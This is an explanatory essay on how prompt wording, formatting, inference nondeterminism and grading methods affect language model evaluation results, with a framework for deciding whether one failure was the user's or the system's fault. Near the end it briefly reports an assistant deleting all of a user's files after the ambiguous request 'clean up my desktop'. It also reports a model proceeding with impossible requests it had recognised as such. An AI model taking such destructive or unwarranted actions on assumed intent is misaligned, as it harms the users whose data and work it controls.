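*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) found that changing only a prompt's formatting could change accuracy by as much as 76 points. The study covered 53 classification tasks and kept the words the same, varying only features such as capital letters, spacing, the punctuation after a label and the numbering of options. Testing every format on every item would have taken too much computation, so the software tested formats on small batches of items, concentrating first on the formats that looked best and then on those that looked worst.

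The largest difference in accuracy between two such formats was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B on one task. The median spread across tasks and models was 7.5 points, and GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56. Even ordinary spreads could change which model looked better. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model led by at least two points in a different format.

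Mizrahi and colleagues varied the instructions rather than the formatting, testing 20 models on 39 tasks and grading about 6.5 million answers. Small edits sometimes changed scores a lot, and in opposite directions. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the score of one version of Google's Flan-T5 by an average of 28 points and raised that of a larger version by 46. On a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words, GPT-3.5's score rose from 4% to 70% when the words appeared in quotation marks. Rankings also changed, with one model coming first under one instruction and ninth under another.

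Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that the right measure depends on who is evaluating the model. A deployer who will use one fixed instruction can reasonably compare models by their best instruction, if they confirm the choice on fresh examples. A developer presenting a new model should report the average across instructions. The two measures can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 74% with its best instruction and 17% on average.

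Cao and colleagues studied how models perform when a user happens to pick the worst wording. They wrote everyday requests in 11 wordings each and had GPT-4 Turbo judge each answer against one of its own. Llama-2-70B-chat's win rate was 54.9% with the best wording for each request, 29.2% on average and 9.4% with the worst. These are win rates rather than accuracy, and any noise in the judging would widen the gap between the highest and lowest of 11 scores. The 45-point gap shouldn't be compared with Sclar's 76 points, because Cao and colleagues chose the best and worst wording separately for each request, while Sclar and colleagues chose one format for a whole task.

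Cao and colleagues also tried to predict which wordings would be worst, but neither the models' internal representations nor how predictable the text was to them reliably identified those wordings. Even among three Llama models, only 2% of requests had the same worst wording for all three, and across all seven models there was almost no overlap.

Since then, researchers have moved from comparing formats over whole datasets to following individual questions, and from multiple-choice answers to free text. Some of the early alarm has faded. Mizrahi and colleagues warned that testing with a single instruction reveals very little about how models compare, whereas Faghih and colleagues found that accuracy on the original wording tracked average accuracy closely enough to be used for comparing models. Better models and clearer prompts probably both reduced sensitivity, but the studies used different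 tasks and changed different parts of the prompt, so their figures don't show by how much.

### A proposed mechanism

As a partial explanation of prompt sensitivity, Liu and Chu offered an inequality that limits how far the log probability of the correct next token *y* can differ between two prompts with the same meaning. To derive it, they treat a model as a smooth mathematical function. If the lists of numbers that represent the two prompts inside the model, *h*₀ and *h*₁, are close together, a straight-line approximation (a first-order Taylor expansion) gives the difference:

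Δ log *p*(*y*) ≈ ∇ log *p*(*y*) · Δ*h*, where Δ*h* = *h*₁ − *h*₀

The gradient, ∇ log *p*(*y*), measures how strongly the log probability responds to a small change in each number. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the limit is the length of the gradient multiplied by the distance between the lists.

If the gradient had length 0.1 and the two lists were 2 apart, the log probability could change by at most 0.2, so the probability could rise by at most about 22%. A model would be insensitive to wording if either factor stayed close to zero. In the 11 models that Liu and Chu examined, the gradient shrank from layer to layer, but not by enough to offset the growing distance, so the limit rose. Within each model family, models with a lower limit tended to be less sensitive on an existing measure.

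Liu and Chu copied the internal state from one prompt's run into the other's, so that the two representations matched, and let the model continue. In a Qwen model with four billion parameters, the log probabilities had differed by 2.49 on average before copying, roughly a twelvefold difference in probability. Copying the state a quarter of the way through the layers reduced this to 1.66, halfway to 1.06, and three-quarters of the way to 0.73, or about twofold. Part of the drop occurs because a late copy leaves few layers in which the two runs can diverge again. The experiment confirms that the difference passes through these internal states, but it doesn't explain why training produces models that represent equivalent prompts differently.

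Liu and Chu also compared kinds of edits. On a set of open-ended instructions, typing errors shifted the model's internal state the most, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, then synonyms. This only weakly supports the advice to check spelling, because a larger shift doesn't necessarily change the answer. Their main text and appendix contradict each other on whether reordering a prompt has more effect than replacing a word.

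The theory has two weaknesses that more data would not fix. The straight-line approximation holds only when the two lists are close together, but the main finding is that they end up far apart. The method also measures only the next token. Some of the 12 templates in the main experiment end by asking for the letter A, B, C or D, while others stop after the last option. When the template doesn't ask for a letter, a model might sensibly start its answer with "The". The probability of the bare letter would then fall even if the model went on to choose the same option, and the method would count this as prompt sensitivity.

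## Separating wording from chance and from faulty grading

When a model's answer is marked correct for one wording of a question and incorrect for another, the cause may be chance or faulty grading rather than the wording. The model might answer the same prompt correctly on the next try, or both answers may have been right and the grader rejected one because of its form. In a table of results, these cases look the same as prompt sensitivity. The difference matters for blame because users can't prevent chance errors by choosing different words, and a grading mistake isn't the model's failure.

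### Why identical prompts get different answers

A model on a shared server often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, where the answers should be identical. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so a difference in text doesn't always change the grade.

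The root cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model's scores come from a huge number of such additions, and when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher.

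The order of addition can change between two runs of the same prompt because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the quickest way to add up the numbers depends on the size of the batch. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab argues against another common explanation, that the many parts of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work in an unpredictable sequence, and points out that a GPU can repeat the same multiplication on the same data 1,000 times with identical results.

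When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic to use the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers about Feynman came out identical. The change also slowed the software. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that hardware also affects results. They ran four models with seven or eight billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which differed in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, had a standard deviation of 9 points across the set-ups. It was only 1 point on a benchmark of 500 problems, so the small number of questions in AIME'24 probably explains part of the variation.

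At one point where two runs diverged, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in the second. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, so they have many chances to reach a near-tie. Calculating with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers removed nearly all of the variation.

Developers and deployers who run their own models could therefore offer repeatable answers if they accepted some loss of speed. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls this a "tractable engineering problem", and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a faster method that, for part of the model's arithmetic, gave identical results on three types of GPU. People who only send prompts to a hosted model can't make these changes. Fixing the random seed, the number that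 determines the random picks, isn't enough because it leaves the rounding differences in place (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

Repeatable answers would make failures easier to investigate, but two similar prompts could still get different answers, as with the gene rankings in *When Stability Fails*.

### How much comes from wording and how much from chance

A tester can separate the effect of wording from chance by running each wording many times. Suppose a model answers four wordings of one question correctly 100%, 100%, 90% and 30% of the time. A user who picks one of the four at random and sends it once has an 80% chance of getting a correct answer.

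Variance measures how widely results spread around their average. For a result that is either right (1) or wrong (0) and is right with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so here the total is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. This total splits exactly into a part that lies between wordings and a part that lies within them. If wording *j* has the success rate *p*ⱼ, the average rate is *p̄* and there are *k* wordings, then

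*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = (1/*k*) Σⱼ (*p*ⱼ − *p̄*)² + (1/*k*) Σⱼ *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)

| Wording | Success rate | Between wordings: (*p*ⱼ − 0.8)² | Within wording: *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.085 | 0.075 |

So wording accounts for 0.085 of the 0.16, or a little over half, and chance for the other 0.075. Someone who got a wrong answer with wording C was unlucky and would probably get a correct one by sending the same text again. Wording D is itself a problem, even though it works nearly a third of the time.

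A model that gets every wording right 80% of the time also has a total variance of 0.16, but all of it is chance. If a tester ran each of four wordings once, this model would still get at least one right and at least one wrong 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴). The variance between wordings would appear to be 0.12 on average, more than the true figure for the model that is sensitive to wording. With 20 runs of each wording, that average would fall to 0.006. Small differences take even more runs to detect. Wording C would get a perfect score in ten runs 35% of the time and look as good as A and B.

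Many testers avoid this work by setting the temperature to zero, as Faghih and colleagues did. That removes most of the chance, but it can exaggerate the effect of wording. Suppose the model in the table chose between only two tokens, one right and one wrong. At temperature zero it would always choose the more likely one, so wording C would rise from 90% to 100% and wording D would fall from 30% to zero. The variance between wordings would more than double, from 0.085 to 0.1875. The result would correctly show that D favours the wrong answer but misstate how often people using the product at its normal temperature get that answer.

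In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times on every model at its default settings, and an automatic system rated the ideas for originality. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality, the choice of model 41%, and chance 11%. The remaining 12% arose because some prompts worked better with some models than with others. The prompt explained only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, and chance explained 34%.

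The 36% is not a measure of prompt sensitivity, because five of the ten prompts asked for something different from the basic one. One told the model to adopt a highly creative persona, and another told it to avoid generic ideas. Prompts that ask for originality should produce more original answers. The result for the number of ideas is a better warning about single runs. Chance had eight times as much effect as the prompt, so comparing two of these prompts by counting the ideas in one answer to each would mostly measure chance.

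### Graders that mistake form for content

Researchers often score multiple-choice questions without having the model write an answer. They calculate how much probability the model gives to each listed option and count the most probable one as its choice. For written answers, a simple program may search the text for an expected pattern, such as a letter in brackets. Both methods take little computation, but both can mark a model wrong for expressing the right answer in an unexpected way.

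Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier research came from such methods. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format, such as whether the options had letters or numbers, but not the question itself. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%.

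Hua and colleagues then had the models write their answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each one matched the correct answer in meaning. Gemma-2's standard deviation fell to 0.005, or half a percentage point, and its average accuracy was about 90%. The model could apparently answer the questions all along, and the earlier scoring method had failed on some templates.

The problem is rigid grading rules, not all grading rules. On MATH, a set of maths problems, Hua and colleagues graded answers with a program that recognises equivalent expressions, and the ranking of the models was as stable as with the model grader.

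Hua and colleagues' evidence on rankings is weaker for GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions, than for ARC-Challenge. For the same four open models, using the model grader raised the average correlation between rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 for GPQA Diamond, but that figure includes three commercial models, which probably made the ranking easier by being clearly better than the rest.

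Their own human check raises a more serious problem for their conclusion. For each benchmark, they had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions had answers that were all correct or all incorrect across the templates. The figure was 88% on SimpleQA and 52% on GPQA Diamond. So for 27% of the questions, whether the model succeeded depended on the template, even with human graders and with random sampling switched off.

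Hua and colleagues describe this variation as minimal, and it may be for comparing models. But even on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's overall accuracy barely moved because gains and losses cancelled out, the model answered seven of the 50 questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. Better grading removes the 28-point swing in the average but doesn't account for the changes on those seven questions.

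The grading problem persists in newer models. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained English and Spanish models on the same documents, translated for the Spanish ones. They tested one-billion-parameter versions on easy science questions. The English model led by 5.3 points when the researchers scored the models by the probability of each option, but when the models had to write their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

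Janeiro and colleagues also replaced each correct option with whichever paraphrase the model gave the highest probability. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for the smallest models and 14 for larger ones. This comparison is unfair because the correct option gets several tries and the wrong ones get only one. Giving the extra tries to the wrong options instead lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points. They therefore recommend giving every option several phrasings and keeping the best score for each, which measures capability rather than reliability. This method reduced the gap between the English and Spanish models to less than a point. They found similar effects in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters.

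A strict grader isn't always faulty, however. If a deployer's software accepts only the letter B and the model writes "the second option", the product fails, even though a person would accept the answer. The grader should be as strict as the use requires. When a person will read the chatbot's reply, the grader should usually judge its meaning.

### Models as graders

Using a model as the grader avoids rigid matching but adds another prompt, and the grader can be sensitive to its wording. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) had five models grade the same material with an original grading prompt and four paraphrases. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When a grader received an identical prompt five times at a temperature near zero, kappa was 0.89. Across the paraphrases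 it averaged 0.40, although another passage in the paper gives 0.24.

Some of the paraphrases may not have been equivalent. One prompt asks whether a response is "understandable" and another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend", and a dense legal letter could pass one test and fail the other. But ten people who worked from the same sets of instructions reached a kappa of 0.80, so the differences in meaning can't account for much of the models' disagreement. (Subasic and colleagues rescaled the human figures to run from 0 to 1, which may flatter them.)

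Agreement also depended heavily on the task. It was 0.69 when models judged whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence, 0.47 when they judged correctness, and 0.28 when they judged the overall quality of open-ended responses. It also varied by grader. On correctness, one open model from OpenAI reached 0.85 and a Qwen model only 0.20. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a very small test. GPT-4o-mini's usual preference was the same under two equivalent grading prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's was the same on seven.

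This doesn't overturn the results of Hua and colleagues. Their grader had to decide only whether an answer matched a reference, whereas Subasic and colleagues asked for a correctness score from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for judgement. Hua and colleagues also repeated the ARC-Challenge test with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and got almost the same accuracies. Grading every answer with the same prompt helps too, because any harshness or leniency applies equally to all wordings, unless the grader reacts to the style of the answers. For subjective judgements such as helpfulness, a difference in scores between two wordings of the user's prompt could easily come from the grader.

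### Repeated runs on current models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how often chance and small changes in a task cause failures. The researchers, who work at Google, tested 18 current models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 simple tasks. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The tasks form 136 families of four related prompts, and each model attempted every prompt six times, without tools or a system prompt.

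The results use two measures with confusingly similar names. If a tester draws *k* attempts at random from those made, pass@k is the probability that at least one is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all are. Kelly and colleagues credit pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues and pass^k to a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues. For a prompt on which the model got *c* of *n* attempts right,

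pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose a model gets five of six attempts right. Its pass@1 is simply its accuracy, 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, since any four attempts must include a correct one. Its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, because only five of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the wrong answer. The first measure describes capability, and pass^4 is closer to reliability.

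Kelly and colleagues' main measure, family pass^4, multiplies the pass^4 scores of the four prompts in a family. The result is the probability of getting all 16 answers right, four for each prompt. Even a system with an independent 98% chance of success on each call would get all 16 right only about 72% of the time (0.98¹⁶).

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 | Family pass^4 at low reasoning effort |
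|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 94.5% | 89.2% | 67.6% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 61.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% | 8.4% |

All columns except the last show results at the highest reasoning effort tested. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by less than 7 points on a single attempt but by 29 points on family pass^4. A small part of that difference comes from refusals, which Kelly and colleagues count as failures. Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts. Without refusals and a few cut-off answers, its family score would have been 67.4%.

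If every attempt were independent, the single-attempt scores would imply a family pass^4 of about 70% for Astra and 23% for Opus 5.5. Both did much better because their failures were concentrated on a few prompts. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts and the other half from prompts with mixed results, though the split varies by model. Astra's pass@4 and pass^4 are almost equal, so it nearly always either succeeds or fails consistently on a given prompt, and trying again would rarely help. GPT-6 Luna's two scores are 24 points apart, so chance affects its results far more.

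For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families where the model failed at all, it failed on only one prompt and solved the other three on all six attempts. Prompt sensitivity could explain this pattern, but so could differences in difficulty, because the prompts in a family are not paraphrases and their answers may differ. In one family, the prompts ask for the colours of the second letter of each word, the third letter, every vowel, and the second consonant, each with a different picture. In a spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts drew only 11 wrong answers in total. If arbitrary quirks of wording caused the failures, different models would be more likely to fail different prompts.

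For the same reason, the study probably overstates how many of the failures come from unreliability. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the capability, because they can solve at least one prompt in nearly every family. But reading the second letters in one picture doesn't prove that a model can read the third letters in another. A model that fails a prompt six times out of six may well be unable to do that task.

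Giving models more time to reason usually helped. Higher effort raised the family pass^4 of Gemini 4 Carbon from 63.1% to 80.5% and that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 35.3% to 67.6%, but it made almost no difference to Gemini 4 Neon or Claude Opus 5.5. The benefit was greatest for tasks with symbols and text. Gemini 4 Carbon improved from 55.1% to 97.5% on maths and step-by-step procedures, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual tasks.

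The scores also don't show how often models fail at ordinary simple tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model from a test panel had failed it, so they excluded everything those models always got right. Sixteen of the 18 models in the results were released after this selection, which makes comparing them fairer but doesn't make the prompts typical. People also got some of the tasks wrong. They answered 90.8% of the first prompts in each family correctly, even after the researchers had removed families whose first prompt too many people failed, and nobody tested whether a person could get 16 out of 16.

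Grading was probably a minor problem here, since most tasks have short answers. A Gemini model graded the answers, and when Claude Fable 5.2 checked those marked wrong, it flagged only 3% as possibly acceptable. It didn't check the answers marked right, so it couldn't catch any that should have been marked wrong.

Misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The nine best models had family pass^4 scores of 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images. So current models answer simple written questions more reliably than the overall scores suggest, but even the text scores allow for failures that a single successful test would miss.

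## Deciding whether one failure was the prompt's fault or the system's

A tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks how much notice to give before moving out. The chatbot answers one month, but the lease requires two. A friend rewords the question, gets the right answer and tells the tenant to write better prompts. In this invented case the friend may be right, but one successful retry is very weak evidence. Someone judging the dispute can do better with six checks:

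1. Run the original prompt again, many times, without changing anything.
2. Run several ordinary paraphrases equally often.
3. Ask whether a competent person given the same text would have understood it.
4. Ask whether the "better" prompt adds information or only changes the words.
5. Ask whether anyone could have known beforehand that it would work.
6. Try it on similar questions and on the next version of the model.

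To rerun the prompt, the tester needs its exact wording, the earlier conversation, any files, the model version, the settings and the system prompt. Some of these will have to come from the deployer. A rerun with a different model or system prompt tests a different system. The tester should also decide before the rerun what counts as a correct answer.

### The hindsight error

Suppose every reasonable wording of the tenant's question gets a correct answer 80% of the time. If 1,000 tenants ask it, 200 get a wrong answer. If all 200 then reword the question, 160 of them get a correct answer and seem to have proof that their first wording was at fault. But 160 would also have got a correct answer by sending the first wording again. The other 800 tenants have no reason to reword the question, so nobody sees that 160 of them would go from a correct answer to a wrong one if they did.

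The error gets worse when a critic tries several prompts and presents only the one that worked. If every wording fails 20% of the time, a critic who tries three has a 99% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.2³).

Now suppose the tenant's wording works only 30% of the time, while the friend's still works 80% of the time. The friend's retry is as likely to succeed as before, so its success doesn't help distinguish the two situations. The original failure is some evidence of a poor wording, because a poor wording fails 70% of the time and a good one 20%. Someone who began by thinking the two situations equally likely would put the chance of a poor wording at 78% (0.7 / 0.9) after the failure, and would keep it at 78% after the successful retry.

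Rerunning the first prompt serves as the control. In ten reruns, a wording that works 80% of the time should get about eight correct answers, while one that works 30% of the time should get about three. The chance that the poorer wording gets at least eight is below 1 in 600.

### Rerunning and rewording

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* shows how misleading a single run can be. Wunderlich, writing for Opper, which sells access to language models, told 53 models that a user wanted to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Eleven models answered correctly on a single run, but only five of them did so in all ten further runs. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time and then wrong ten times in a row. GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time and then right in six of ten runs.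 A user who got the wrong answer from GLM-4.7, reworded the question and succeeded would probably have credited the rewording.

Ten reruns are enough to recognise a prompt that usually works, but not to show that a prompt never works. If all ten fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. After 20 failures in a row, the upper limit is 14%.

If the original prompt usually succeeds when rerun, the failure was mostly chance. If it usually fails, the tester should run perhaps five paraphrases, ten times each, because even a model that always gives the same wrong answer to the original prompt may answer a paraphrase correctly.

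People like the user should write the paraphrases before anyone has seen the results, and someone should check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates prompt sensitivity with a pair of questions about the Blue and White Niles. A model correctly answered Khartoum when asked at which city they meet, but answered "Sudan's confluence" when asked at which "geographical location". The second question no longer asks for a city, so the answer is vague but hardly a failure.

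Sometimes a model fails on every paraphrase. Six of the seven models in *The Model Says Walk* (2026) preferred walking in all six phrasings of the car wash question, so switching between those phrasings would not have fixed the error. The seventh, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six, but chose it in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs. The two tests used different distances and ways of reading off the answer. A test meant to settle a dispute should therefore copy the conditions of the original failure as closely as possible.

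Wording and chance can both contribute to a failure. Suppose the original prompt fails 40% of the time and its paraphrases fail 10% of the time on average. Of every 40 failures with the original prompt, about 10 would have happened anyway, and the wording accounts for the other 30, or 75%. Nobody can tell which group a particular failure belongs to, but 75% is a much better estimate of the wording's share than a single retry can give.

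### What the original prompt made clear

The tester can check whether a prompt was clear enough by showing it to people who know the subject but not the dispute, and asking what they would do with it. They should see everything the model saw, including the lease. Anthropic advises customers to think of Claude as "a brilliant but new employee" who doesn't know their norms and workflows. It makes sense to choose human readers who don't know them either, because a close colleague may fill gaps in the prompt from memory.

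One reader's answer is not enough to judge a prompt. Wunderlich also had a survey company put the car wash question to 10,000 people, and only 71.5% correctly chose to drive, though that was better than 46 of the 53 models managed over ten runs. The question contained everything needed to answer it, so these mistakes don't make it underspecified. The people had two buttons to choose from and no particular reason to think hard. The tester should ask whether the text was sufficient, and expect some competent readers to answer wrongly even when it was.

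The tester next compares the two prompts. If the friend's version mentions that the tenant is still within the fixed term, it adds a fact that may change the answer, whereas replacing "How much notice do I have to give?" with "What notice period applies to me?" changes only the wording. When a new prompt does both, the tester can separate the effects by adding only the new fact to the old wording and running that.

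A prompt can also add a method without adding any facts. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, put the car wash question to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, 20 times under each of six conditions. The model never answered the bare question correctly. A system prompt that described the user's car and said it was parked in the driveway at home raised the success rate to 30%. Another, which added no facts but told the model to set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order, raised it to 85%. In all 17 successes with that second prompt, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, and in the three failures it described the task in terms of the person.

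So a critic who told this user "you forgot to say where the car was" would have been mostly wrong. Jo tested only one question on one model, so the percentages won't carry over to other tasks. But the result shows that a failure didn't necessarily come from missing information just because more text fixed it. A deployer can also put a general method like this one in the system prompt for everyone, whereas each user would have to discover it separately.

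### Whether anyone could have known

After each failure, Jo asked the model how the car would get washed if the user walked. When the original prompt was just the bare question, the model then corrected itself in 19 of 20 cases. Jo acknowledges that this follow-up is leading, and anyone able to ask it already knows the answer. A critic who has seen the wrong answer has the same advantage when writing a better prompt.

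In *Prompting Science Report 1: Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested how well simple prompting advice holds up. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now well behind current models, and ran each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times in each of four wordings. The baseline told the model how to format its answer, and the second version left that instruction out. The third began with "Please answer the following question" and the fourth with "I order you to answer the following question".

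Meincke and colleagues counted a question as passed at three levels, which required the model to get it right all 100 times, at least 90 times, or at least 51 times. With the baseline wording, GPT-4o passed roughly 30%, 36% and 47% of the questions at these levels. They describe the strictest result as hardly better than random guessing, which would get 25% on a single attempt. That comparison understates the model's performance, because random guessing would almost never get the same question right 100 times in a row.

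Politeness made no clear difference to GPT-4o's overall results, but it mattered a great deal on some questions. GPT-4o scored 61 points higher with "Please" than with "I order you" on one question, and 63 points lower on another. These are the extremes from 198 questions, but with 100 runs of each wording, chance can't plausibly explain gaps that large. A user who followed the advice to be polite would have gained on the first question and lost on the second.

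Without the formatting instruction, the share of questions GPT-4o answered correctly in every run fell by 8.6 points. The share it answered correctly in most runs barely changed, so the instruction seems mainly to have made its answers more consistent. Meincke and colleagues conclude that constraining the format helps in some cases and may hurt in others, although only the benefit is clear in their overall results.

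Later work in the series also gives little support to universal prompting tricks, according to summaries in Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*. Offering models tips or threatening them did not significantly improve results. Results on some individual questions again swung dramatically, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit. Telling a model it was a world-class expert didn't reliably make it more accurate. Telling models that already reason before answering to think step by step improved results only marginally, and responses took 20–80% longer.

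Razavi and colleagues tried to automate such predictions. They generated nine variations of each of 11,469 trivia questions and tested whether software could predict from a prompt alone if a small Llama or Mistral model would answer it correctly. The best predictor was right about 66% of the time on one set of questions and 71% of the time on a harder set. But the published figures imply that the models answered only about one in nine of the harder prompts correctly, so always predicting failure would have been right almost 90% of the time on that set. When the researchers asked the Llama model to predict success, it did so for more than 90% of the prompts.

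These were small models, and better predictors may exist now. But a critic who says the user should have known better ought to point to information that existed before the failure, such as a published guide for that model or a warning in the product. A prompt the critic found by trying variants until one worked doesn't meet that standard.

The critic can also choose a wording for 20 similar leases before seeing any answers. The tester then runs that wording and the tenant's several times each. If the critic's wording does clearly better across the leases, it reflects a skill the tenant could have learned, but if it does better only on the original lease, it is a fix for one question.

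Changing the model version provides another test. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, reran the four-step prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. But Jo didn't run the bare question on the newer model, which may no longer have needed the four-step prompt to succeed. Even if a prompt stops working after an update, the user could have been expected to know it before the update if the developer had recommended it for the earlier version.

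### Five kinds of failure

The results of these checks usually point to one of five causes, each with a different party responsible.

| Cause | What the checks find | Example | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Competent readers can't tell what the user wants, and adding the missing fact to the old wording fixes it | A request for "the weather" that names no city | The user, if they could have known that the fact was needed; otherwise the developer or deployer, if the system guessed |
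| Impossible task | Every wording fails on nearly every run | A request for live weather from a model with no live data | The developer or deployer, unless the product made the limit clear |
| Wording effect | The original usually fails and its paraphrases usually succeed | The parking ticket question | The developer, and a deployer that could have found the problem by testing |
| Chance | The original usually succeeds when rerun | A lease question that works eight times in ten | The developer and deployer, who decide what failure rate to accept |
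| Interference by the system prompt | The same request succeeds without the deployer's instructions and fails with them | A coaching product whose instructions make the model answer before it reasons | The deployer |

A user who asks for something impossible has made a mistake, but a good system should point it out. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 requests that nobody could carry out as stated, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or fuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined in 54.8% of cases, and eight of the 12 did so in under 30%. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went ahead on 44% of the requests. Wu and colleagues selected requests that made models fail, and newer models have replaced several of those tested, so these figures don't show how often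 models fail this way in ordinary use.

Interference from the system prompt is the hardest cause for a user to detect. Jo's second study began with a fault in InterviewMate, a product that coaches people for job interviews. Jo put the four-step method inside the product's system prompt of more than 60 lines and asked Sonnet 4.6 the car wash question again. The model had been right every time with the short system prompt, but now it was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

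Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to state a conclusion before working it out. In one test the model began with "Short answer: Walk" and then explained that the user had to drive the car there. The product's system prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and to keep most answers to 30–60 words, so the experiment can't show which instruction caused the error. But the user's question was the same throughout, so the cause was in the deployer's text.

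The car wash question doesn't fit neatly into one row of the table. Six models failed on every phrasing in *The Model Says Walk*, but Jo's method worked on another model that had always failed without it. In both cases, someone typing the plain question would have gotten a wrong answer. Calling that a prompting failure would mean expecting ordinary users to supply a reasoning procedure with a simple question.

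### When the system could have asked

The hardest cases are those where the user left something out and the system guessed. In an example from OpenAI's (2025) published rules for model behaviour, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The instruction was ambiguous, but a competent human assistant would have asked before deleting anything. OpenAI wants its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

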